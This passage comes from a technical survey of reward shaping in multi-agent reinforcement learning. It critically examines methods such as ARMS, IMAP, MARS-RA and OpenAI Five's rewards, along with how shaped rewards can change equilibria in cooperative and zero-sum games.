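The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct ranking. If the better trajectory has a learned return of 2 and the worse one has 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the returns are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Training the network to lower the loss raises the learned reward of steps that occur mostly in the better trajectories. The agent then trains on the learned reward for a while, which produces new trajectories, and the program updates the network again.

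SORS replaces the original reward with the learned one. Memarian and colleagues considered using the learned reward as a potential, which would have preserved the optimal policy. They decided against it because a fixed potential works like a set of starting values, and its effect can wear off as the agent learns. They tested SORS on six simulated locomotion tasks that delivered the accumulated reward every 20 steps. The underlying algorithm learned faster with SORS than without it on all six tasks, and on five it did about as well with SORS as with the simulator's own dense reward.

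With several agents, the learned reward also depends on how the partners behave. Suppose both robots are at the box, the program compares single steps, and the network's input includes a robot's own observation and action but not its partner's action. Waiting earns 0. Lifting earns 10 if the partner lifts too and −5 if it doesn't, so lifting earns more than waiting only when the partner lifts. If the partner lifts with probability p, the loss is lowest when the learned reward for lifting exceeds the learned reward for waiting by log(p/(1 − p)).

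That difference is −1.10 with a partner that lifts 25% of the time and 2.20 with one that lifts 90% of the time. If half the stored comparisons come from the earlier period and half from the later one, the difference is 0.30. The robot and its partner therefore each train on a reward that lags behind the other's behaviour.

### How ARMS works

Abboud and Gal extended SORS to several agents in *ARMS*. Their method alternates between two phases:

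1. The agents act and update their policies with a standard algorithm, using only the learned reward. The program stores segments of their experience, each 16 steps long.
2. The program draws 8,192 pairs of segments from a store of up to 16,384. For each agent, it checks which segment brought that agent more original reward, and it adjusts the reward network to rank the two segments the same way.

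The reward network takes one agent's observation and outputs a reward for each of its five possible actions. All the agents share this network and a policy network, so every agent's experience helps train both. The formula for P in the ARMS paper has the worse segment in the numerator, which would reward bad behaviour. This is probably a misprint, since agents trained with ARMS earned more original reward than the others.

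### When the same ranking gives the same equilibria

Abboud and Gal base their design on a theorem about rankings. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent i faces a single-agent problem. Suppose that nothing in this problem is random, and that for every pair of possible trajectories τ and τ̃,

Rᵢ(τ) ≤ Rᵢ(τ̃) exactly when R′ᵢ(τ) ≤ R′ᵢ(τ̃),

where Rᵢ is the original return and R′ᵢ the learned one. Agent i then has the same best responses under both rewards. Without randomness, the agent can choose the trajectory it will get, and both rewards put the same trajectories at the top. If the condition holds for every agent, whatever the others do, the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

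The proof computes the other agents' actions from their histories, so it assumes that they never randomise. The agents in the experiments do randomise, because their policies assign probabilities to actions. With a partner that randomises, one choice can lead to several trajectories, and the agent has to weigh how much reward each one gives, which a ranking does not show.

Suppose a stag hunt gives each agent a reward of 4 for hunting together, 0 for hunting alone and 3 for playing safe. Lowering the safe reward to 1 preserves the ranking of the rewards but can change the best response. Against a partner that hunts half the time, hunting averages 2, so the best response changes from playing safe to hunting. Both pure equilibria remain, but the mixed equilibrium, in which each agent hunts just often enough to make the other indifferent, moves from hunting 75% of the time to hunting 25% of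 the time.

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) studies games in which all players move once, at the same time. It proves that a rule that converts each player's payoffs separately can preserve the equilibria of every such game only if it multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it changes an agent's return only by a constant. Preserving only a ranking allows many other changes, so it does not guarantee that the equilibria stay the same.

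The condition of exact agreement is also hard to meet. In the climbing game, a reward that depends only on an agent's own observation and action has to give a0 the same value whether it led to 11 or to −30. The network instead learns how often an action wins comparisons. In the box game, the learned reward therefore favors lifting over waiting only if the partner lifts more than half the time, although lifting is actually better whenever the partner lifts more than a third of the time. If the partner lifts 40% of the time, lifting earns 1 on average, but its learned reward is 0.41 below the one for waiting, so the robots would learn to stay idle.

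In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the same effect lowers the threshold for hunting from 75% to 50%, which favours hunting. A reward learned from rankings can therefore push a group towards either equilibrium, depending on the payoffs. Abboud and Gal present the theorem as the motivation for ARMS and acknowledge that their loss encourages, but does not guarantee, agreement with the original ranking. Memarian and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly meet the assumptions of the theorem's single-agent version.

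### High rewards without reaching the goal

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on path-finding on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles. Whenever an agent reaches its goal, it gets a new one. A route planner marks waypoints on the way there, and the agent earns 0.01 each time it enters one. The researchers made this reward harder to learn from by paying it in a lump every 10, 20 or 30 steps. They compared ARMS with no shaping and with a potential based on the distance to the goal in rows and columns. The total waypoint rewards with independent learners, averaged over ten runs, were:

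| Agents | Delay in steps | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

ARMS had no advantage when the reward arrived immediately. As the delay grew from 10 to 30 steps, agents without shaping lost more than half their reward, while agents with ARMS lost a fifth. The potential used for comparison was a rather weak baseline, because it ignores walls and so can lead an agent into a dead end. A potential that counted the remaining waypoints would have been a harder test.

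However, the agents that collected these rewards with ARMS almost never reached their goals. Abboud and Gal measured throughput, the total number of goals the agents reach per step. It was 0.002 with 8 or 16 independent learners and 0.010 with 32. At 0.002, the whole group reaches one goal every two 256-step episodes. The agents had learned to move back and forth, collecting a waypoint reward on every second step, much like the robots that pace beside the box.

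Abboud and Gal explain this as a feedback loop. Early in training the agents keep blocking one another, so the stored segments cover few kinds of behaviour. The reward network learns to rank those segments, so it gets little information about alternatives. The agents then adapt to this reward and produce even more of the same behaviour.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a fixed set of comparisons is not enough to find a Nash equilibrium if all the data come from a single joint policy. The data also have to cover what happens when one agent deviates and the others do not. Two robots that have both stopped lifting, for example, produce no data on what lifting would achieve.

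More exploration helped in the path-finding task. When Abboud and Gal raised the exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35, throughput rose to 0.034 with 8 independent learners, 0.031 with 16 and 0.118 with 32. With 32 learners, that is about 30 goals per episode, or just under one per agent. With a shared evaluator, 32 agents did almost as well, but 8 agents still reached only 0.005. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, the one with the median reward, and the results for 16 independent learners varied between test episodes by more than their average.

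Abboud and Gal conclude that agents trained with ARMS complete tasks more often than the baseline agents, but they report throughput only for ARMS. The rewards in the table do not show which agents completed more tasks. They come from the setting with little exploration, where agents with ARMS earned the most reward but reached almost no goals, so unshaped agents with half the reward might have reached more goals.

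They also tested the agents trained with more exploration on 50 new maps. The 32 independent learners had 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, 6.6 with the potential and 7.8 without shaping. Agents with ARMS also generally collected waypoint rewards faster. These results are better evidence of coordination than the training reward, although agents that pace in separate corridors would also collect rewards and avoid collisions.

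The experiments provide little evidence about sparse rewards in the strict sense, because an agent that follows its route is rewarded at regular intervals. The delay still caused problems for the rankings. A 16-step segment that starts at a random time has a one in five chance of containing no reward when the delay is 20 steps, and almost an even chance when the delay is 30. If the reward falls on the first step of the segment, it is mainly for steps that came before the segment.

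When success is rare, SORS may have nothing useful to rank. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that SORS can fail if the agent never produces a trajectory with a non-zero reward. The problem would be worse in the box game, because until the robots first lift together, their trajectories differ only in how often a robot has lifted alone. The program would therefore learn a reward that discourages lifting.

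### Ranking whole episodes by their outcome

*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) introduces a method called IMAP and tests it on StarCraft battles in which the only feedback is whether the team won or lost, given at the end. IMAP compares complete episodes, training a reward model to give winning ones higher totals than losing ones, and divides that reward among the agents. Unlike *O-MAPL*, an earlier method by the same researchers that learned from a fixed set of recorded episodes, IMAP collects new episodes as it trains, so both the reward and the data keep changing.

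For each agent, IMAP learns a value qᵢ for its observation and action and a value vᵢ for its observation alone. The agent's reward is

rᵢ = qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) − γvᵢ(o′ᵢ),

where o′ᵢ is the next observation. The team's reward is a weighted average of the agents' rewards. Over the rest of an episode, the discounted sum of an agent's rewards can be regrouped as the current qᵢ plus the discounted differences qᵢ − vᵢ at all later steps. If vᵢ equals the average of qᵢ under the agent's policy, the later differences average to zero, so the agent in effect learns from its current qᵢ. In the door game, opening the door could therefore get a high value straight away, provided the model has learned that episodes with an open door tend to be won.

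If vᵢ is inaccurate, an agent that follows its own reward may neglect its effect on the others. Bui and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error that depends on how much the gap between vᵢ and the average qᵢ varies across states, so a constant gap does no harm. The bound applies to learning from full returns, while the experiments used a common approximation. It also concerns the learned team reward, so it does not guarantee that the agents will win more battles.

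They compared six methods over five runs each. These are some of the win rates for four of them, in percent:

| Battle | Win/loss signal only | Simpler reward model | IMAP, same signal for all agents | IMAP, separate signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 32.0 | 38.1 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
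| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 14.4 | 17.2 |

Learning a dense reward accounts for most of the improvement. Giving the agents separate signals added between 0.5 and 3.7 percentage points across the nine battles, about as much as results varied between runs. Separate signals helped more in simulated robots where different agents controlled different joints, raising the average return on a hopping robot from 296 to 361. In a further comparison on three battles in a lighter simulator, IMAP had the best average in two and TAR² in the third.

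These tasks test learning from rare feedback better than the path-finding task does, because a team that never wins gets the same signal from every episode. They also come closer to meeting the conditions that preserve equilibria. If every win must receive the same score and every loss the same lower score, the learned return is a rescaled version of the original, so the best responses stay the same even when partners randomise.

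But IMAP discards pairs with equal outcomes, so wins can receive different scores. Suppose one plan always wins and its episodes score 1, while another wins 60% of the time with a score of 5 and otherwise loses with a score of 0. Every win outranks every loss, yet the riskier plan has the higher average score, 3 compared with 1. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that ranking episodes well does not make the learned scores match the original outcomes in size. IMAP's model also made some ranking errors. It correctly ranked 89% of new pairs of episodes from the hopping robot, compared with 81% for the simpler model.

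### Potentials from models that interpret images

A pretrained model can estimate how promising a situation is without examples of the team succeeding. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues use CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors so that matching ones point in similar directions. They render the current state of a simulated football match as an image and compare it with an instruction, such as one describing cooperative attacking play. The potential is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, except at the end of the match, when it is zero.

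Every 50 rounds of training, a larger model processes a replay and selects the next instruction from a prepared list. Since the potential changes only between matches, the shaping rewards within each match still cancel as they would with a fixed potential. The method therefore avoids the uncertainty about rankings in ARMS, although a change of instruction can disrupt what the agents have learned.

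Ma and colleagues trained football teams of eleven that were rewarded only for goals. Against an easy opponent, their CLIP-guided method learned more slowly than most of the others but ended with the highest win rate. Against a hard opponent, it continued to improve, while the competing methods stopped improving about halfway through training. Their teams had one player dribbling towards the goal while the others wandered to the edges of the pitch. The CLIP-guided teams also did better than teams with a conventional potential, based on how dangerous each position of the ball had been at the 2018 World Cup.

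When the researchers kept one instruction throughout, the teams developed a recognisable style. An instruction that favoured attack, for example, led to many shots. Since a potential does not change the equilibria, these differences also suggest that it influences which policy a team finds.

*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning failed when a language model revised a potential during training and the old and new values did not cancel. The shaping rewards were only about 5% as large as the original ones, so the failure was not caused by shaping outweighing the task reward. The paper also identifies a problem with replay memories, which usually store the total reward. After a revision, that total includes shaping from a potential that no longer applies. A program could avoid this by storing the original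 reward separately and recomputing the shaping whenever it replays a step.

### Asking a model which agent helped more

MARS-RA has a multimodal model compare the robots' contributions instead of judging the state. Wang and colleagues show the model each pair of camera images in both orders, because such models can favour whichever image comes first. MARS-RA then finds the scores that best fit all the answers, using the same formula for P as SORS, and rescales them to add up to 1. *DPM* had earlier used language models to compare agents, but MARS-RA turns the results into potentials, which makes it safer when the model is wrong.

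Because the potentials always add up to 1, the shaping rewards reflect how well each robot is doing relative to the others, but not whether the team is making progress. With γ = 0.99 and an unchanged set of robots, the shaping rewards of all the robots add up to −0.01 at every step before the end, however well the team does. One robot can therefore get more only if its teammates get less. The final step cancels these gains and losses, so the equilibria stay the same, but robots could still compete with one another while they are learning.

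In simulation, MARS-RA reached success rates of 52% for passing through a doorway, 68% for herding sheep and 46% for collecting balls. The tasks used two to four robots, some of which dropped out when their batteries ran low. MARS-RA did better than the football method's potentials and a version in which the model scored each robot directly. Two robots trained in a simulated copy of a real room then passed through the real doorway in 16 of 25 attempts.

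The best models gave the right answer in just over 70% of comparisons, measured against a dense reward that the robots did not see. Most mistakes came when all the robots faced a wall. Asking more questions improved the results, especially with weaker models. Repeated questions can average out random errors, but not an error the model makes every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the robots does not remove the non-stationarity caused by their learning.

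### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as code before training starts. The reward then stays fixed for a whole training run, which removes one of the two moving targets. Researchers usually train the agents, give the results to the language model and ask it for a better reward. *LERO* (2025) applies this idea to rewarding each agent for its own contribution.

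*An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025), which deals with groups of vehicles driving in formation, found that successive versions of the reward could still differ widely between runs. To address this, it uses a set of prompts to get the language model to make a specific kind of change to the best reward so far, such as adding one component or simplifying an existing one. Another prompt is used to get a reward based on a different idea, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

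Reward code that a language model writes without constraints is usually not potential-based, so it can create new equilibria. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) warns of incentive drift, in which a reward intended for a cooperative team leads its members to compete. For example, a bonus for the first robot to reach the box could give each robot a reason to block the other.

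Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by restricting the language model to potential-based rewards. The model proposes new settings based on the agents' behavior. A poor choice can still slow learning or lead the agents to a worse equilibrium, but the researchers would see the lower score because they evaluate the agents on the original sparse reward, without shaping.

A reward written for one scenario may rely on details specific to that scenario. *GARDEN* (2026) tests for this by having a language model develop one reward program for a family of related tasks. The program is then used unchanged in scenarios that were unavailable during design. The model can read the environment's code, inspect training records and test drafts in short training runs. With the same number of drafts and trial runs, GARDEN did better than two simpler ways of giving the model feedback, which scored 84.2% and 79.2%.

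This is evidence that better feedback helps a language model write rewards, but it does not show how the model compares with a human expert. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes that comparison on tasks that include robot manipulation and traffic. Its hypothesis is that rewards written by language models will come close to expert ones in a tenth of the design time. The paper outlines the experiments but does not run them.

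### When every agent learns its own reward

ARMS and IMAP pool the agents' experience to learn a reward. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested what happens when each agent has to learn a reward alone, from its own observations. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Akella compared this method, DMARL-RSA, with independent learners and with MAPPO, which uses a shared evaluator:

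| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 | 0.89 |
| Independent learners | −23.19 | 0.96 |

Akella concludes that learned rewards cannot overcome the basic difficulty of coordinating without shared information. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It used one task with three runs per method, and the winning team covered the fewest landmarks, although covering them was the task. Akella attributes this to clever positioning that reduces the total distance to the landmarks, but a team that stayed very close to them should also have covered more of them.

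The rewards may not be comparable. The original reward subtracts distances and collision penalties, so it can never be positive, and MAPPO's score of 1.92 must include the bonuses that Akella added for covering and approaching landmarks. Akella writes that all three methods received these bonuses, but the list of settings includes them only for MAPPO and the independent learners. MAPPO also had a higher learning rate, although the text gives the same rate for all three.

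The results for ARMS do not contradict Akella's conclusion, because the "independent" learners in ARMS share a policy network and a reward network. A fairer test would train the same agents once with separate reward networks and once with a shared one, and score both groups on the original reward alone.

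## Shaped rewards in competitive games

A poorly chosen bonus in a competitive game can give the opponents a common interest. A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' rewards add up to zero at every step. A contest that gives the winner 1 and the loser −1 at the end, with no rewards before then, is zero-sum. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that fighting games scored this way have at least one Nash equilibrium, whose policies no opponent can exploit. A player's expected return is also the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, so it matters much less which one the learners reach than in the box game.

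Adding shaping rewards F₁ and F₂ to a two-player zero-sum game keeps it zero-sum only if F₁ + F₂ = 0 at every step. Bonuses for good play usually violate this. Suppose two tennis players take turns hitting the ball, each stroke is one time step, and γ = 0.99. Winning the point brings 1, losing it brings −1, and the designer adds 0.03 for every touch. A player who hits a winning shot gets 1.03, and the point ends. If both players keep returning the ball, the one about to hit gets 0.03 on every second stroke forever, for a discounted total of 0.03/(1 − 0.99²), or about 1.51. The other player's discounted total is about 1.49. Both get more than they would by winning, so an endless rally is an equilibrium. Any touch bonus above about 0.02 has this effect.

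### Subtracting the opponent's bonuses

The usual repair is to subtract each player's bonus from the other player's reward:

r₁′ = r₁ + F₁ − F₂ and r₂′ = r₂ + F₂ − F₁.

Adding the two lines cancels the bonuses and leaves r₁ + r₂ = 0. In the tennis example, every touch now gives the hitter 0.03 and takes 0.03 from the opponent. An endless rally is worth only 0.015 to the player about to hit, while a winning shot still earns 1.03.

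For two teams of n players, the designer can subtract the opposing team's average reward from each player's reward. If team A's rewards add up to S_A and team B's to S_B, team A's new total is S_A − n × S_B/n = S_A − S_B. Team B's is S_B − S_A, so the two totals sum to zero. This works only if the teams are the same size.

Even so, the players now compete for a mixture of victory and bonuses. Suppose one strategy wins 60% of games, loses the rest, and collects as many bonuses as its opponent. Ignoring discounting, its average return is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Another strategy wins only half its games but averages 0.3 more in bonuses than its opponent, so its average return is 0.3. Although the game is still zero-sum, the second strategy has the higher return despite winning less often.

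The fighting games in *Reinforcement Learning* carry both risks. Baseline algorithms could not learn to fight well from the win signal, so the agents received a weighted sum of the damage they inflicted and the damage they took, plus a bonus for winning or a penalty for losing. Users can set the weights to make an agent more or less aggressive. If damage inflicted counts twice as much as damage taken, two agents that do equal damage to each other both gain reward from the exchange.

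*Reinforcement Learning* also states that the fighter who wins more often always has the higher average reward. This is true only if the bonus for winning is large enough. With equal weights, a fighter who wins 60% of rounds by 10 hit points and loses the rest by 90 has an average damage margin of −30. The bonus for winning and the penalty for losing would each have to exceed 150 hit points to make the fighter's average reward positive.

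Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. If each player's bonus comes from a potential, then

F₁ − F₂ = γ(Φ₁ − Φ₂)(s′) − (Φ₁ − Φ₂)(s),

so the difference is potential-based too, and the shaped game is zero-sum with its original equilibria. The subtraction is not even necessary for the equilibria. Without it, the players' returns add up to −Φ₁(s₀) − Φ₂(s₀), a constant that they cannot increase by prolonging the game.

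### Turning opponents into partners in Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues changed the rewards in the video game Pong to see when two opponents would start to cooperate (*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2015). An independent deep Q-learner controlled each paddle, with only the screen as input. The player who missed the ball always received −1, and the scorer received ρ, which the researchers varied from 1 to −1. The two rewards add up to ρ − 1, so the game is zero-sum only at ρ = 1. At ρ = −1, the players always receive the same reward and form a team.

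After 12.5 million training steps, each pair played ten games:

| Scorer's reward ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies got shorter as ρ fell from 1 to 0, and very long ones appeared only when ρ was −0.75 or lower. Even at those values, rally length varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543 hits at ρ = −1. In some rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight across, which they could keep up almost indefinitely.

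The serving times show that the agents also avoided losing the ball by not serving. The player who has just scored must press a button to restart play. When ρ is 0 or less, a point can never bring a positive reward, and the agents learned not to serve, so their cooperation consisted partly of not playing. Tampuu and colleagues would expect a delay of about 400 frames if the agents pressed the button only through random exploration.

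Two equally good players each average a reward of (ρ − 1)/2 per point, so any ρ below 1 should give them some reason to delay serving. At ρ = 0.5, however, the players still served fairly quickly, which may be because they overestimated values. In the zero-sum version, both players' value estimates were typically about 0.5, although the expected return for equal opponents is 0. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that cooperation might appear at higher values of ρ if the estimates were more accurate.

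### OpenAI Five's rewards

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. The developers wrote its reward function at the start of the project, based on their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. It included:

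| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |

A kill brings a great deal of gold and experience, both of which earn rewards, and the −0.6 penalty for the kill itself reduces the total.

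Berner and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, which makes the game between the teams zero-sum. They modelled the bonuses loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero who loses gold keeps the reward for gaining it, whereas potential-based shaping would deduct that reward. The best strategy under these rewards may therefore differ from the one that wins most often.

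They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes become much stronger during a game, so without this correction the late game would produce most of the reward and the agents would neglect the opening. The correction also makes winning matter more as the game goes on. After 40 minutes, destroying a barracks is worth 0.78 to each hero, while a win is still worth 5.

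A weight called team spirit, τ, determines how much the heroes share. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team average is ρ̄, the hero learns from

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 0.4 and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, that hero gets 0.304 and each teammate gets 0.024. At τ = 1, all five get 0.08. The total is 0.4 either way, so the game between the teams stays zero-sum. Within a team, a low τ can make heroes compete for gold, much as selfish agents do in mixed-motive games, but it also gives each hero a clearer signal about its own actions.

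Berner and colleagues therefore started at τ = 0.3 and raised it to 0.8 in one long training run and to 1 in another. In shorter tests, τ = 0 worked best at the very beginning and τ = 0.5 somewhat later. These tests stopped at a rating of about 175, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. They support starting with a low τ, but the benefit of full sharing late in training remained a hypothesis.

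In another small test, the researchers removed all the bonuses and rewarded only winning or losing. To their surprise, the agents reached a rating of 155, well above a hand-written program's rating of about 100, though they needed much more experience than agents trained with the bonuses. They played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

This run also had a planning horizon of one hour instead of three minutes. With a three-minute horizon, a win half an hour away has a weight of about e⁻¹⁰, or less than one ten-thousandth, so the agents could hardly have learned from it. With a one-hour horizon, the weight is about 0.61. The bonuses had allowed the other agents to learn with a short horizon.

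### Letting wins choose the weights

Designers can also use a population of agents to find the bonus weights. Each agent learns with its own weights and plays against the others. Agents that lose too often copy the networks and bonus weights of stronger ones, with small random changes. The bonuses guide learning, but the original reward determines which bonus weights are kept. In the tennis example, a player with a touch bonus of 0.01 would finish the point while one with 0.03 would try to prolong it, so the smaller bonus would spread.

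*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used this method for capture the flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A population of 30 agents evolved a separate weight for each of 13 kinds of events. At first the agents gave a large weight to picking up the enemy flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

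Agents trained by ordinary self-play on the win signal alone learned nothing. With fixed rewards for game events, self-play agents improved but levelled off below strong human players. The evolved population surpassed those players, and a pair of its agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. These results do not isolate the effect of the evolved weights, because the agents in the population also had more varied partners and opponents and a different network with a better memory.

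In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) made cleaner comparisons in simulated two-against-two football by adding components one at a time to a population of 32 agents. Evolution improved the agents even without bonuses. When the researchers then added bonuses for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal, the agents began to beat a randomly moving team much earlier.

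The weight on running towards the ball soon fell, and the agents stopped crowding around it. They also learned to pass without a bonus for it. Liu and colleagues tested passing by giving a player the ball with two opponents in front and a teammate to one side. After 5 billion training steps, the pair completed 0 passes in 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, they completed 76 and 56 respectively.

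Giving each reward its own evolving discount factor sped up learning further, so the agents reached a given standard after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion. The horizon for goals grew longer, while the one for running to the ball stayed short. These agents had the highest rating in a tournament among all the trained agents, but they eventually did worse against the three test teams than agents with a single discount factor. The three test teams formed a cycle, in which each usually avoided defeat against the next. The strategy that wins most often and the weights that evolution selects can therefore depend on the opponents.

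Evolutionary tuning also works less well when there are too many shaping rewards. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), players with extra rewards for coordination moved and controlled the ball about as well as players without them but did worse overall. The ball travelled towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. The paper suggests that the rewards conflicted and that a population of 16 may have been too small to tune them all.

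*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes tuning bonuses to produce a sophisticated strategy as extremely hard and resource-intensive. The researchers used different bonuses mainly to produce varied opponents. For example, a reward based on the distance between players led to a high-pressing style. Later training improved these opponents' policies, so no single set of bonuses had to produce a strong team.

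### Learning from wins in 2025 and 2026

Two agents trained for the online strategy game Generals.io allow a more direct test of whether shaping is still necessary. Players spread their armies over a grid, much of which they cannot see, and win by capturing the opponent's base. When an agent plays a copy of itself, every game that ends in a capture gives one side a win, so success need not be as rare as it is for a cooperative team. But players moving at random seldom find the opponent's base, and a win reveals little about which of several hundred moves mattered.

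In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent to imitate human games and then improved it by self-play. When rewarded only for winning, the agent settled on reckless attacks that experienced players could fend off. They added a potential based on the log ratios of the players' land, armies and castles. Since log(x/y) = −log(y/x), one player's potential is the negative of the other's. With a discount factor of 1, the shaping is therefore zero-sum without subtracting the opponent's shaping reward.

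The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. If the final potential was zero, both agents had the same optimal strategies, so the difference in results comes from how close training brought each agent to them. After further training against earlier versions of itself, the shaped agent ranked among the top 25 players.

A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a superhuman agent without human games or shaping (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its only reward was ±1 at the end of each game, and games lasted about 730 turns on average. During a two-month test, it came first in all ten weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the shaped agent from 2025, losing the other when its connection failed. These results aren't evidence against shaping, because the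 new agent also used a different network and trained for seven days on four GPUs, while the shaped agent trained for 36 hours on one.

The win signal was still not enough on its own at the start of training, so Straka and colleagues used a curriculum. They first placed the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of its games against a random opponent, they increased the distance, in five stages up to 17 to 28 cells.

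They also ran a controlled test of shaping, with four runs for each reward and the same curriculum for both. The potential was

Φ = 0.3 clip(log(a/a′)/log 1.6) + 0.3 clip(log(l/l′)/log 1.3),

where a and l are the player's army and land, a′ and l′ are the opponent's, and clip limits each ratio term to between −1 and 1. With equal armies and 30 cells against 25, the leader's potential is 0.21 and the opponent's is −0.21. The limits stop the potential from rewarding a player for extending a lead that is already large. The discount factor was 1 and the final potential was zero, so the guarantee applies.

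Shaping slightly hurt performance on average for the first 1,500 training iterations but then helped. Between 5,000 and 6,000 iterations, the shaped agents led by an average of 149 Elo points (a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games). By 10,000 iterations the average lead had fallen to 93 points. Two of the four pairs of runs were level by then, while in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to keep shrinking, since their final agent trained on about ten times as many frames. That is plausible, but with only four pairs and such different results, shaping might still help some runs for much longer.

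In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones to race through gates. The standard approach rewards a drone for every bit of progress towards the next gate. They instead gave a reward of 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the opponent, and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and abrupt steering.

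In simulation, drones trained this way won an average of 91% of races against three alternatives, across two tracks with and without obstacles. One alternative learned from the same reward but trained alone, so competition contributed to the result. Drones that trained alone on the progress reward flew well on open tracks but never completed a lap with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues blame the penalty for moving away from a gate. A drone regains that loss when it comes back, apart from discounting, so the reward probably did more to keep drones from discovering detours than to lower the return from taking them.

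Although they call their reward sparse, it still rewards every gate, and it is not zero-sum, because the two drones together receive 15 per gate. Making it zero-sum could be dangerous. Under the actual reward, a drone that expects to trail for a whole lap of six gates gets 30 for following the leader and −2 for a collision that takes both drones out of the race. If the other drone's reward were subtracted from its own, it would get −80 for following and 0 for the collision, so crashing would be the better choice.

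The drones adapted to their opponents without any reward for tactics. They learned to block, and they averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent but slowed to 5.3 once it had crashed. They were less reliable against unfamiliar opponents. In three real races against a drone trained with progress and overtaking rewards, the competitively trained drone crashed every time, twice while clearly ahead, and all three races were draws. The other drone flew poorly and lost to every other opponent, but it behaved in ways the competitively trained drone had not seen in training.

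## Misleading auxiliary rewards and how to withdraw them

A bonus that gets agents started can later stop them from doing the task well. Agents trained with ARMS, for example, paced back and forth for waypoint rewards and almost never reached their goals. If a designer can't find a better bonus, they can keep the current one separate from the original reward or remove it once the agents have got started.

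*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) compares several ways of using a flawed bonus in a small StarCraft battle. The agents control three marines and receive 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The bonus rewards damaging the enemy but not staying alive.

| What the agents learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| Win reward only | Too sparse to learn a good policy |
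| Damage bonus only | Won about half their battles |
| Both added together, with or without tuned weights | Won about half their battles |
| Damage bonus first, win reward from midway | Learning could become unstable |
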